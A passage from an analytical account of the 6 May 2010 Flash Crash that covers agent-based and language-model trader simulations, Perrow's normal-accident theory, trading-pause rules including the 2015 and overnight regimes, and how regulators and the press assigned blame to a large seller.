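The ordinary trader can interrupt this by buying or adding buy orders. If it gets 80% of the turns, the fast traders have about one chance in ten million of taking all of the next ten. The chance is about one in a thousand if the ordinary trader gets half the turns, and about one in three if it gets 10%.

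Each run lasted 100,000 periods, or just under 17 minutes of trading. A run counted as a crash if the highest and lowest prices within about a minute differed by more than 5% of the starting price. The researchers did 100 runs at each level of participation by the ordinary trader. To represent the extra selling pressure from Waddell & Reed's program, they then repeated the experiment and raised the chance that each of the ordinary trader's orders was a sell order from 50% to 54%.

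| Ordinary trader's share of turns | Runs that crashed, balanced orders | Runs that crashed, extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |
| 1% | 97% | 99% |

The mix of traders affected the crash rate much more than the seller did. Cutting the ordinary trader's share of turns from 80% to 50% raised the crash rate by 53 percentage points, while the extra selling never raised it by more than 15. When the ordinary trader had 80% of the turns, the seller had little effect. This fits the idea that a large sale is dangerous mainly in a market that is already fragile.

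The experiment does not show that market composition mattered more than the extra selling on 6 May, because it compares a large change in the mix of traders with a small change in selling. Aldrich and colleagues consider the extra selling conservative, since many others were also selling that day. The definition of a crash may also hide part of the seller's effect. It includes sudden rises, which should make up about half the crashes when orders are balanced. Extra selling could turn some of those rises into falls without changing the total.

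The model also treats a large seller's selling and the mix of traders as separate, though they were probably connected. The researchers set ordinary traders' participation by hand, whereas on 6 May firms withdrew partly because prices were falling. A large seller could therefore have changed the mix of traders as well as adding to the selling.

### Whether the rules build in the crash

A crash is unsurprising in a market where two of the three traders sell because the price is falling. These fast traders have no position limits and never pause. Aldrich and colleagues say they did not intend the rule to describe high-frequency trading accurately. The E-mini records support it only in part, because high-frequency traders tended to sell when the price fell but kept their holdings small.

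The simulated crashes also differ from the real one. A run can count as a crash even if the price does not recover. On 6 May, the E-mini took about three and a half minutes to lose nearly 5%, which was too slow to meet the model's one-minute test.

Other models produce instability without any traders programmed to follow the price. Clack, Court and Zaparanuks (2014) modelled market makers that only try to keep their holdings within limits. A market maker that holds too much sells the surplus immediately. If another market maker buys it, that one may now hold too much and sell in turn. Delays make this worse, because until a sale is confirmed, the market maker's records still show the surplus and it may sell the same contracts twice. They found that such delays and feedback could cause wild swings and price crashes even though each strategy looked stable by itself. This result answers the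 charge of circularity better than the three-trader model does, because the instability comes from an ordinary form of risk control.

In *Rock around the Clock*, Jacob Leal and colleagues (2014) found another way for a simulated market to crash. Their slower traders act at set times, while their fast traders act when the price moves. Flash crashes occurred when the fast traders left a wide gap between the best buying and selling prices and many of them sold at once. When fast traders cancelled orders at a higher rate, crashes became more frequent but shorter.

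How far such results apply to real markets depends on calibration, choosing a model's settings so that its output matches trading data. Many modellers check only that their market reproduces "stylized facts", general patterns found in most markets, such as the clustering of turbulent periods. Platt and Gebbie (2016), in *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading*, calibrated a simple model of fast and slow traders and argued that this check can be inadequate. A follow-up, *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016), questions the setting that Jacob Leal and colleagues used to vary the number of fast traders, although their model reproduces several stylized facts. One suspected weakness is that most traders in that model choose their order prices without looking at the order book.

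To calibrate the three-trader model, researchers would need to estimate from order records how often fast firms sell after a two-tick fall, how much they sell, and how large a position they will accept. They would also need to measure how many ordinary traders were active each minute. Ideally they would choose these settings using data from other days and then test the model on 6 May.

The model should also produce orderly trading on days when the real market did. Aldrich and colleagues describe a good test case, 9 August 2011, when the Chicago exchange handled more messages than on any previous day. Conditions were tense and prices followed a path similar to that of 6 May before the plunge, but trading remained orderly. If a calibrated model crashed as often under that day's conditions as under those of 6 May, it would not explain why the market crashed on only one of the two days.

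### Models built from E-mini data

A team at the University of Virginia based the behaviour of its simulated traders on regulators' data on the E-mini. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2012), in *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500*, simulated several classes of trader that differ in how quickly they send orders and where they place them in the order book. Hayes, Paddrik and colleagues (2012), in *Agent Based Model of the E-Mini Future*, describe six classes, from small traders who act about every two hours to high-frequency traders who act about three times a second. Market makers may hold up to 120 contracts each and high-frequency traders up to 3,000. The team scaled the market down to 1/32 its real size to make the simulation manageable.

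Most of these traders have no strategy and draw the size and price of each order at random from the pattern recorded for their class. The fast traders are more likely to buy when the book holds more buy orders than sell orders, and to sell when it holds fewer. They also follow the crowd in the three-trader model, but here the team found this habit in the data.

Basing the rules on data does not make a model good at forecasting. Hayes and colleagues say that agent-based models do not accurately predict quantities such as volatility, but can show how an outcome changes as a market rule becomes stricter. In their experiment, simulated traders had to leave each order in place for a minimum time, and volatility generally fell as that time rose from zero to 1.25 seconds. The experiment assumed that traders would not change their behavior under the new rule, an assumption the researchers thought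 was probably false.

Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2024), in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, came closer to simulating 6 May. They calibrated an E-mini market that runs in steps of a tenth of a second, then added a copy of the selling program. The market crashed, and they judged the crash consistent with the historical record. The crash was smaller when fundamental traders, who trade on what they think the contract is worth, acted more often. Its size also depended on the program's share of volume and on how much market makers could hold, but neither effect was always in the same direction. Raising a market maker's limit could make the crash larger or smaller, depending on where the limit started. Because the researchers could change the seller and the state of the market separately, their results are stronger evidence than the three-trader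 model that the two combined to produce the crash.

A model of one contract cannot show how a crash spreads. Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, adapted the Virginia team's traders to markets in several assets and added investment funds that hold some of the same assets, bought partly with borrowed money. For example, a fund might own $100 million of shares, bought with $25 million of its own money and $75 million of borrowed money, under a lender's rule that it can hold at most four times its own money. If the shares fall by 5%, they are worth $95 million and the fund's own stake shrinks to $20 million. It can then hold only $80 million of shares, so it has to sell $15 million worth. Those sales push prices down for other funds with the same shares, and some of them may have to sell too.

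The danger depended strongly on how the trading programs behaved, how funds managed their borrowing, and which funds held which assets. In some circumstances the system was more stable when funds' holdings overlapped more, which surprised the researchers. Their results suggest that precautions may work better than intervening once a crash is spreading.

This contagion differs from the kind investigators described in the crash of 6 May. Paulin and colleagues left out derivatives that link assets directly and put all trading on one exchange, so their model has no arbitrage between futures and shares. The model shows another way that individually sensible rules can spread a crash, but no evidence discussed so far shows that forced sales by indebted funds spread the 2010 crash to New York.

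### Traders based on language models

Some recent simulations base part of their traders' behaviour on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026) used a model only to choose the settings. They gave it data from around 66 sharp falls in Bitcoin futures, asked how four types of trader would behave, and used the answers to simulate a market of 100 traders. The market crashed in 17.6% of 500 runs, compared with 0.8% when the settings were drawn at random from broad ranges.

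Market makers in this simulation withdraw one after another as volatility passes their individual thresholds, much as many firms did when their safeguards triggered on 6 May. But the researchers wrote that rule into the model, and a higher crash rate does not by itself make a model more realistic. They limit their causal claims to the simulator.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested whether three language models with a position of 300 shares would buy, sell or hold after various recent price changes. The position was either newly bought or already losing money. The DeepSeek model sold in 89% of its answers when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and the position was losing money. Gemini sometimes sold in that situation but often bought after a fall if the position was new. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded on price changes alone.

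Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of simulated traders with these habits into a market for one share worth $100. Other traders always bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above. Without the AI traders, a large sale lowered the price by 2.6%. With 300 DeepSeek traders, the same sale caused a fall of at least 5% in 94% of runs. A bigger sale, which lowered the price by 9.2% without the AI traders, caused an average fall of 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek traders. Luna traders had no effect on either fall. No participant in these runs was attacking the market or had been hacked.

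The larger fall grew to 35.9% when the 400 DeepSeek traders made decisions every minute instead of every four. Variety helped somewhat, since an equal mix of the three models reduced it to 12.8%. In a deeper market, with twice as many of the traders who buy below $100, the smaller sale lowered the price by only 2.2%, even with 400 DeepSeek traders present.

The simulation also tested two kinds of safeguard. With stop-loss orders that sold a trader's shares after a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks made the price fall by more than half. Capping each trader's holdings and halting its trading after a 3% loss kept the traders from deepening the 9.2% crash. This doesn't show that pauses are harmless in general, because the simulated market always keeps the traders who buy below $100 and so can do without the AI traders. On 6 May, many of the firms that paused had been supplying the buy orders.

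These numbers are for a thinly traded share, and a deeper market would take more traders to crash. The traders' behavior in each situation is also based on only nine answers. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the 17.3% fall usually stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%, but the proportion of runs in which 300 DeepSeek traders turned the smaller sale into a crash ranged from 40% to 100%.

Language models can also change their behaviour in response to one another. In *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), six models repeatedly forecast the price of an asset worth 60. The actual price was their average forecast plus 3, divided by 1.05, so high forecasts led to prices almost as high. If every model forecast 100, for example, the price would be about 98. Only two of the six models had formed price bubbles in markets of their own copies, but the mixed market formed bubbles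 in about half of 50 runs.

Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60 among copies of itself. When it was placed with five models that followed trends, it also began to follow trends, earned more than the other models and made prices more volatile. Testing each model on its own would not have revealed this. But the experiment has no order book or large seller, and its bubbles build over several rounds of forecasting, so it is better evidence about herding than about sudden losses of liquidity.

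Language models may also be worse than people at finding a stable price. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), they traded in double auctions, where both buyers and sellers propose prices, and their markets settled near the competitive price less reliably than those of human traders. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, says only that flash crashes are "mechanistically plausible".

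### From a possible crash to the actual one

Simulated markets can crash because fast traders follow the price, because market makers pass surplus contracts to each other, or because safeguards remove buyers one after another. Because any one of these can be enough, a simulated crash does not show which of them occurred on 6 May, and several could have occurred together. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that other models could reproduce the crash and that analysts do not have the specifications of the programs trading that day.

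A more demanding test would require a model to match the order of events as well as the size of the fall. High-frequency traders' combined holdings would have to stay within about 4,000 contracts, and the E-mini would have to recover while shares such as Procter & Gamble were still falling. A model with a single asset cannot reproduce this difference in timing.

A model without a spoofer can show that a crash does not require spoofing, but even if it matched the real crash perfectly, spoofing could still have affected the market that afternoon. Aldrich and colleagues therefore used market data, not their simulation, to test whether orders like Sarao's moved prices.

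## Whether the crash meets the tests of a normal accident

Simulations show that a market could crash without a culprit, and the record of 6 May allows some checks on whether the real crash did so in the way Perrow describes. In a normal accident, trouble spreads through interactions nobody planned and leaves people too little time to step in. Safety devices add interactions of their own, and no single broken part explains the outcome.

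Min and Borch argue that the crash fits this description. They draw on 189 interviews at 141 institutions and on fieldwork at Tyler Capital, the London trading firm that lost its undersea cables in 2017. The interviews took place between 2017 and 2020, so they are better evidence of how automated markets work than of what happened in 2010. For the crash itself, Min and Borch rely mainly on official documents and earlier research.

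### Applying Perrow's tests

Unplanned interactions are the easiest to find. US shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges and over 40 other venues, and trading programs react to order books that other programs are changing. In *Large-scale Complex IT Systems*, Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues (2011) explain why nobody could have prevented such interactions by design. They call such a market a "coalition of systems", in which programs work together only because it suits their separate and often hostile owners. A firm can test its own program thoroughly, but it can't test it against its rivals' programs, which are secret and may change at any time. They attribute the crash to interactions that none of the owners or developers had foreseen, not to software bugs.

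"Unforeseen" is too strong for parts of the sequence. The Chicago exchange built its five-second halt because it expected chains of stop-loss orders, and arbitrageurs deliberately link the Chicago and New York markets. The surprise was how these familiar mechanisms combined.

Sommerville and colleagues also say that no indicator warned of instability beforehand. Yet the total value of buy orders in the E-mini had fallen by more than half between the morning and 2:30. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, cite research in which a measure of the danger that order flow posed to market makers rose before the crash. Researchers identified these signs afterwards, and it is much harder to predict which thin market will collapse.

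The time available to intervene varied during the crash. Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from about $30 a share to one cent in seven seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it by hand. But the E-mini's plunge lasted more than four minutes, and the selling program had been running for 13 minutes when the exchange halted trading. Someone at the fund company or its broker could have cancelled the rest of the order if they had understood what was happening. In the early stages, lack of understanding was a bigger problem than lack of time. Perrow's theory covers both problems, but they require different remedies.

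Safety devices added interactions. Perrow argues that precautions can create new kinds of accident by making a system more complex. Princeton University Press's page for *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. On 6 May, firms' own trading pauses removed buyers from a falling market. Min and Borch describe how the ability to trade elsewhere, normally a useful backup, also spread the trouble. When the New York Stock Exchange's systems slowed, many orders went to Nasdaq, and the surge overwhelmed its systems too. The trading halt in Chicago was an exception, since it broke a chain of stop-loss orders and did no obvious damage.

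It is harder to say whether any one failure was decisive. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* summary retells the example that opens Perrow's book, in which someone misses an interview because, in one morning, the coffee pot is broken, the car keys are locked out of reach, a neighbour's car won't start and the buses are on strike. Each problem is trivial and would normally have a way round it, so Perrow blames their combination.

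In a 2015 essay for Nautilus, the risk consultant Chris Clearfield and the academic James Owen Weatherall apply similar reasoning to the Flash Crash. They compare the market to a sandpile, where most grains stay where they fall, but occasionally an ordinary grain starts an avalanche because the pile has become unstable. They argue that either Waddell & Reed or a manipulator could have triggered the crash in this way, so it is a mistake to ask which of them "really" caused it. If one large order were enough to move the market by 5%, such moves would happen far more often.

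That last argument shows that a large order is not enough to cause a crash, but it does not show that the order on 6 May was unnecessary. Without it, the crash might not have come until the next day or the next year. The sandpile analogy also ignores the fact that traders, unlike grains of sand, can deceive others, which matters for blame. Clearfield and Weatherall go further than Perrow by suggesting that markets drift into a critical state by themselves. They offer no measurements from 6 May to support this, and traders were also worried about Greek debt that day.

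The New York exchange's slow public data were a component failure, but nobody has shown that the crash depended on them. If a spoofer was involved, Perrow's condition that nobody did anything seriously wrong would also be in doubt. Leaving that possibility aside, the crash fits quite well with his account of how accidents spread, although most parts of the system were working as their owners intended.

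### What other accident models add

Perrow is pessimistic about what good management can achieve in complex, tightly coupled systems. High-reliability theorists are more hopeful. They study organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe identify five habits these organisations share. Staff look hard for small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the person with the most relevant expertise take charge in an emergency.

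When Tyler Capital's cables were severed, an automatic alert started a procedure that the trading firm had written in advance. The head of trading took charge and consulted engineers, the exchange and the network company before withdrawing from the market. When the connection returned about twelve hours later, staff checked every order and kept a backup network running for another twelve hours. They then held a review to find the cause and judge their own response.

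To prepare for a disaster, Tyler Capital also hired a US law firm in 2018 to run a simulated market panic followed by a mock legal case. Tyler Capital had to loosen some of its controls so that its trading system could go wrong badly enough for the exercise.

But the response to the cable failure took almost 30 minutes, while the E-mini's plunge lasted less than five. Min and Borch point out that staff would probably have acted faster if trading itself had been failing, but they still conclude that high reliability at market speed would need automated responses as well as alert people. Tyler Capital is also a favourable case, since it had gone further toward high reliability than the other firms they met.

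Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) raises the more general question of whether the theory's ideal reduces accidents or is "more chimera than reality". Many of the classic examples are public bodies with no competitors, which makes it easier for them to put safety before profit. Good habits at Knight Capital might well have prevented its losses in 2012, but a market has no management, and firms that are each careful can still all leave it at the same moment.

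Control theorists look at the rules that are supposed to keep a system within safe limits. In *High Frequency Trading, Accident Investigation, and the 6 May 2010 Stock Market*, Vecellio (2014) applied one of their methods, developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, to the E-mini. The method treats an accident as a loss of control, whether or not any part has broken. Control can fail when a necessary command never comes, or when a command is unsafe, comes too early or too late, stops too soon, or goes on too long.

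Vecellio found weak control in two places. Traders could send the exchange any imbalance of buy and sell orders, and nothing acted to correct it. Exchange policy also fixed the trading halt at five seconds, whether or not the market had settled by then. That was probably long enough, since prices steadied soon after trading resumed, but the halt could easily have ended too soon.

This approach leads more directly to repairs than Perrow's does. An exchange could, for example, keep a market closed until enough buy orders had returned. But a controller needs a target. Engineers know the temperature at which a reactor becomes dangerous, but nobody knows the right price of an E-mini. Traders also must be able to send unbalanced orders, because that is how prices respond to news. A market's controls therefore have to rely on substitutes, such as how far the price has moved in the past few minutes.

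In the Swiss cheese model, each layer of protection is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *From latent risk to market collapse* (Haynes, 2026) applies the model to flash crashes and names five layers: circuit breakers, controls on algorithms, monitoring of liquidity, regulatory oversight and human intervention. These layers work as a checklist for 6 May. The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger, the selling program had no price limit, according to the regulators, and liquidity had been draining away for hours.

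The Swiss cheese model of accidents can mislead if it suggests that the holes in a system's defences line up by coincidence. Suppose a market has four defences, and each fails on one day in ten. If the failures are independent, all four will fail together on one day in 10,000, or about once in 40 years of trading. If the same kind of turmoil defeats all four, they will fail together on one day in ten. On 6 May, a rapid fall in prices triggered trading pauses at many firms and made public data dangerously out of date. Adding another defence does little good if the same conditions defeat it.

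### Whether the theory could be wrong

AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a US patient-safety site's summary of Perrow's book, describes major accidents in some settings as "almost inevitable" over time, whatever precautions people take. A crash counts as confirmation of this prediction, but it is hard to disprove because even after a decade without a crash, one could still happen later. Complexity and coupling are also matters of judgment, and investigators may be quicker to see them in a system they already know has failed.

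In *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), Perrow argued that the 2008 financial crisis was not a normal accident. He accepted that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled, but blamed key people who knew they were exposing their firms, their clients and society to great risks.

So even for Perrow, whether a crash is a normal accident depends on what the participants knew as well as on the market's structure. Nothing in the evidence so far suggests that the fund company, or the firms that bought its contracts, knowingly risked a collapse. But if this extra condition lets supporters set aside every disaster that involved serious wrongdoing, they have fewer cases against which to test the theory.

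A fairer test would compare markets over time. If Perrow is right, loosening the links between parts of a market should make large accidents rarer, while safeguards that leave those links unchanged should tend to produce new kinds of problems. The changes regulators made after 2010 provide some evidence on this, and at first sight the frequency of smaller crashes does too.

### Small flash crashes

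Perrow calls an accident normal if it is inherent in the system, even if it rarely happens. Min and Borch blur the difference between inherent and frequent when they describe flash crashes as "a normal occurrence" in today's markets and cite an estimate of about fourteen small ones every trading day.

That figure comes from a count of 18,520 events in US shares between 2006 and 2011. An event counts if a share price moves by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds and ticks at least ten times in one direction before it reverses. Sudden rises count as well as falls, and the price need not return to where it started.

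Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 of these events from the four months in which they were most common, and slightly more than half were rises. October 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, had 2,919, or about 127 per trading day. May 2010 had 491, or about 25 per day. The events therefore bunched heavily in turbulent periods, when the daily rate rose well above the average of fourteen.

The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues, who had analysed the full set, suggested that trading programs were interacting with one another, and doubted that a faulty regulation could be the explanation. Golub and colleagues instead blamed a US rule that protects only the best price on each exchange, and intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader send orders to several exchanges at once.

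Suppose exchange A has buyers for 100 shares at each of $20.00, $19.90, $19.80 and $19.70. Exchange B has buyers for 100 shares at $20.00 and for 5,000 at $19.99. A trader in a hurry to sell 500 shares sends 100 to B, which satisfies the rule, and 400 to A. The price on A drops to $19.70, although B still has buyers for 5,000 shares at $19.99. On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell by $1.89 in less than 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, all but the first of which were labelled as sweep orders.

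Golub and colleagues traced 68% of the events to sweep orders and another 5% to exchanges' automatic routing of orders, and could not classify the rest. They identified the type of order involved but did not show that the price would have held without it. In 38% of cases the best advertised price vanished before anyone traded at it, so other programs' cancellations may have played some part.

Still, if most of these events come from one trader sweeping through one exchange's order book, they are a predictable effect of a known rule and therefore poor examples of a system accident, however many there are. The same explanation cannot account for the start of the crash on 6 May, because the E-mini trades on a single exchange and the rule applies only to shares. But it may help explain what happened next in New York. Golub and colleagues cite a study in which sweep orders made up 32% of share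 volume during the Flash Crash but contributed more than half of the variation in prices.

### Circuit breakers and 24 August 2015

According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the agency approved trial circuit breakers for individual shares in June 2010. In May 2012 it approved the system now in use, called limit up-limit down. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how it works. A share's reference price is its average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, shares of large companies priced above $3 cannot trade more than 5% above or below the reference price, and for most other shares above $3 the limit is 10%. With a reference price of $25, a large company's shares can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to sell drops to the lower limit and stays there for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

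Such bands would have prevented the strangest trades of 6 May. Procter & Gamble fell from around $60 to $39. With a reference price of $60, nobody could have sold it below $57 until the reference price moved or trading had paused and reopened. The bands would have done less to limit the broader fall, because a reference price based on recent trades follows a steady decline.

On Monday 24 August 2015, fears about the Chinese economy led to heavy selling at the start of trading, which severely tested the system. According to an SEC staff research note excerpted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, SPY opened 5.2% below Friday's close, was down 7.8% by 9:35, and had risen above its opening price by 9:40.

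Trading across the whole market is supposed to stop for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls by 7%. It did not stop, because the published index fell by only 5.2%. The index used prices from each share's main exchange, and the New York Stock Exchange, which opens some shares by hand on volatile days, was running late. By 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its companies in the index, so the index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest. If half the index by value is still at Friday's prices and the other half has fallen by 10%, the index shows a fall of only 5%.

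Pauses in individual securities had the opposite problem. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported 1,278 pauses that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. Faulty reference prices were partly responsible. If a security did not trade in its opening auction, the system used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer as its reference price. For example, a fund worth $40 with a bid of $20 and an offer of $44 would have a reference price of $32. A 10% band would then allow trades only between $28.80 and $35.20, preventing the fund from trading at its real value. According to the SEC, the exchanges later found that most pauses involved securities with no trade in the opening auction.

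Some funds were disrupted far more than others. The consulting firm Cornerstone Research studied 462 exchange-traded funds for the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). Trading paused in 90 of them, including 50 where it paused more than four times and one where it paused 11 times. Among three funds that tracked the same S&P 500 index, two had a gap between the best buying and selling prices about six times its usual size. Trading in the third paused twice, and between the pauses its gap reached more than 250 times the average. The pauses may have made that fund harder to trade, or it may already have been in trouble when they began.

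That morning is good evidence for Perrow's claim that safeguards create new interactions. Regulators had added trading pauses to prevent another 6 May, but the pauses combined with late openings and poor reference prices in a way their designers had not intended. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that exchanges made matters worse by responding inconsistently. Something similar may have happened in October 2016, when the pound suddenly collapsed. The Bank of England thought pauses in Chicago futures trading might have amplified the fall, according to The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*.

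The faults of August 2015 were specific and fixable, and in July 2016 the exchanges changed how they set opening reference prices. This counts against a fatalistic reading of Perrow, in which precautions only replace one accident with another. It does not refute his theory, because a trading pause gives people time to think and so loosens the coupling he considers dangerous. Pauses in share trading also do not protect other markets. In October 2014 the price of US Treasury notes rose sharply for six minutes and fell back in the next six, for no apparent reason.

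### The rules in 2025 and 2026

Trading pauses are now routine. The LULD Plan Operating Committee counted 10,763 in 2025, about 43 per trading day and 22.5% more than in 2024. About 65% were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more. The committee saw no need to adjust the price bands, and the plan had no substantive amendments that year. The exchanges believe the system has reduced the harm from sudden price moves, but they are judging a system they run. The number of pauses also doesn't measure how many crashes the system prevented, because some pauses interrupt a fall that would have ended anyway.

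The exchanges have since had to design safeguards for overnight trading, a thinner market. Several were due to open from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Eastern time starting on 6 December 2026. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that overnight trades through brokerages and banks made up only 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter of that year.

The overnight rules differ from the daytime ones in ways relevant to the failures of 2015. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the overnight bands depend on two earlier prices, the official close and the last standard-sized sale as of 7:45 p.m., rather than on recent trades. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher. If a share closes at $50 and last trades at $52 in the evening, it can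 trade between $40 and $62.40 all night. Using two prices makes a single stale price less likely to distort the band.

Reaching a limit overnight does not automatically pause trading. A share's main exchange can halt trading in that share, which then stays closed for the rest of the night. This avoids the repeated stopping and restarting of August 2015, but it relies on someone at the exchange to recognise a problem in time. A share could also fall by almost 20% without reaching a limit. The exchanges describe these rules as a first phase and plan to revise them once they have data from overnight trading.

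## How blame moved from a fund to high-frequency traders

While the exchanges worked out new trading pauses, reporters, senators and traders looked for someone to blame, and at first they suspected that someone had made a typing error.

### The mistyped order

Within hours of the crash, the business channel CNBC reported that a Citigroup trader might have typed "b" for billion instead of "m" for million in an order involving Procter & Gamble. *Dow Plunges Nearly 1,000 Points After Possible Trader Error on P&G Stock* (Glickel and Ventura, 2010) repeated the story, along with Citigroup's reply that it had no evidence that it was involved. The theory looked plausible because Procter & Gamble, one of the thirty companies in the Dow, had lost over a third of its value in minutes.

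The timing was wrong, however. Credit Writedowns' *What caused the crash?* (2010), a blog post updated that afternoon, quoted a friend of the writer who objected that the market went into free fall at 2:39 and Procter & Gamble only at 2:46. The official chronology later put both events within a minute or two of those times. A bad order in Procter & Gamble could not have started a plunge that had begun several minutes earlier. By the next morning Citigroup had denied the rumour.

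This objection does not rule out another version of the rumour. Mother Jones cited a Wall Street Journal report that a trader might have entered an order to sell $16 billion of index futures instead of $16 million. At that afternoon's prices, $16 billion was about 290,000 E-minis. NBC 5 reported that 842,514 E-mini contracts traded in the crucial 20 minutes, so an order of that size, if fully executed, would have been more than a third of the total. CFTC staff examined the ten largest accounts on each side of the market and found only one that had done nothing but sell, and it accounted for about 9% of the volume.

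On 20 May, SEC chair Mary Schapiro repeated to senators the staffs' preliminary finding that there was no evidence of a "fat finger" error (U.S. Senate, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, 2010).

Some people explained the rumour by the purpose it served. Credit Writedowns' correspondent suspected, without offering evidence, that people hoping to profit from the crash wanted investors to think it was safe to buy again. Genova, in *No-Brainer*, suggests that a typing error or a cyberattack was a "more comforting" idea than runaway algorithms. That may be one reason people liked the theory. A simpler one is that Procter & Gamble's price looked like a mistake.

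### Waddell & Reed

The futures records showed one large account that had only sold, and on 11 May Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, told Congress about it. He did not name its owner, and US law generally forbids the agency to disclose such details. Three days later Reuters named Waddell & Reed, and Fortune's *Last week's flash crash catalyzed by one firm* (2010) repeated the name with a statement from the company. NBC 5 reported that a CME document also listed Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Citadel and Jump Trading among the active traders. Waddell & Reed stood out because the other large accounts had both bought and sold.

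The company replied that it had been trading as part of the normal operation of its funds. According to InvestmentNews' *Waddell & Reed*, it believed it was one of more than 250 firms that traded E-minis during the sell-off. This understated its part, because it had about 9% of the volume, while an equal share among 250 firms would have been 0.4%. The company also said that the crash had hurt it, as Financial Planning's *Waddell Mutual Fund Among First 'Flash Crash' Trades* reported. That is a reason to doubt that it wanted a crash, but it could still have helped to cause one.

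The preliminary report of 18 May did not accuse the company of anything. The CFTC and SEC staffs listed six working hypotheses about matters such as the links between futures and shares, stub quotes, and exchanges that slowed trading while others carried on. None concerned a particular firm's conduct. The staffs warned that further data might substantially change their findings. Gensler saw no suggestion that the seller had done anything wrong.

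Two days later he gave senators most of the explanation that the final report would adopt. The seller had limited its sales to a share of market volume, which on another day might have spread the order over several hours. Because volume was about ten times its usual level, the order finished in about 20 minutes. The seller had presumably chosen the limit to protect the market price, but it may have failed to do so.

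### The September report and its headlines

The final report made the sale look less routine. In May the staffs had written that this seller and others had made hedges of similar size before. In September, according to MarketWatch's summary, they counted only two single-day selling programs as large or larger in the previous twelve months, one of them by the same company. That time, it combined manual trading with several algorithms based on price, time and volume, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

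This comparison is the strongest evidence against the company, because the company had once handled a similar order more cautiously. But the two sales were on different days, so one uneventful earlier sale is not enough to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the market. There is also some doubt about who chose the algorithm. The staffs wrote that the fund company did, but Flood objected in *CFTC Acknowledges Error in Flash Crash Report* that Waddell & Reed could not trade E-minis directly.

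The staffs presented the sale as only part of the explanation. They also described a nervous market with few buyers and two liquidity crises, one in the E-mini and another in individual shares. They concluded that a large automated sale "can trigger extreme price movements" under stressed conditions. They also warned that a crisis can develop when many firms withdraw together, even if the withdrawal of any one firm would have little effect.

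Headlines left out much of this. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* used "caused" in its title, but the article called the sale the main trigger at a time of reduced liquidity. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* expressed disappointment that the crash resulted from one trade rather than a confluence of events. The report had described such a confluence, and the column ended by noting that nothing stops high-frequency traders from withdrawing from the market and speeding up a fall.

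The headlines had some basis, since the staffs did put the sale at the start of their account. Chilton found "no one culprit", but he also gave the sale a prominent place among a "handful of unhealthy things". At a joint hearing in December, published as the U.S. Senate's *Examining the Efficiency, Stability, and Integrity of the U.S. Capital Markets* (2011), Senator Carl Levin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same sequence, saying that one large sell order had essentially triggered the crash.

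Policy aims do not explain why Levin blamed a single order and Chilton did not, since both men wanted broad changes. Chilton called for circuit breakers and other "time-outs", and the case for changing the rules looks stronger if nobody in particular was to blame. But Levin also wanted changes, including better surveillance of the markets, even though he blamed one order.

CME Group (2010) had a clearer interest in the matter. It defended the sale as a legitimate hedge, said that its own markets had "functioned properly" and urged regulators to adopt uniform safeguards, particularly in the fragmented share markets. It still made a useful point, that other traders did not know the total size of the fund company's order. Westbrook and Mehta (2010), in *Waddell & Reed E-Mini Trades Said to Help Trigger May 6 Crash*, had reported that regulators thought the trading "spooked" others. If it did,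 those traders were reacting to the selling they could see, without knowing that one company still had tens of thousands of contracts to sell.

Other critics thought the report had blamed the wrong party. The Reformed Broker's *Waddell & Reed Also Kidnapped the Lindberg Baby, Shot JR Ewing* argued that the company had merely "tripped the landmines" already in place. On this view, the sale set off the crash, but the state of the market was to blame.

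### High-frequency traders

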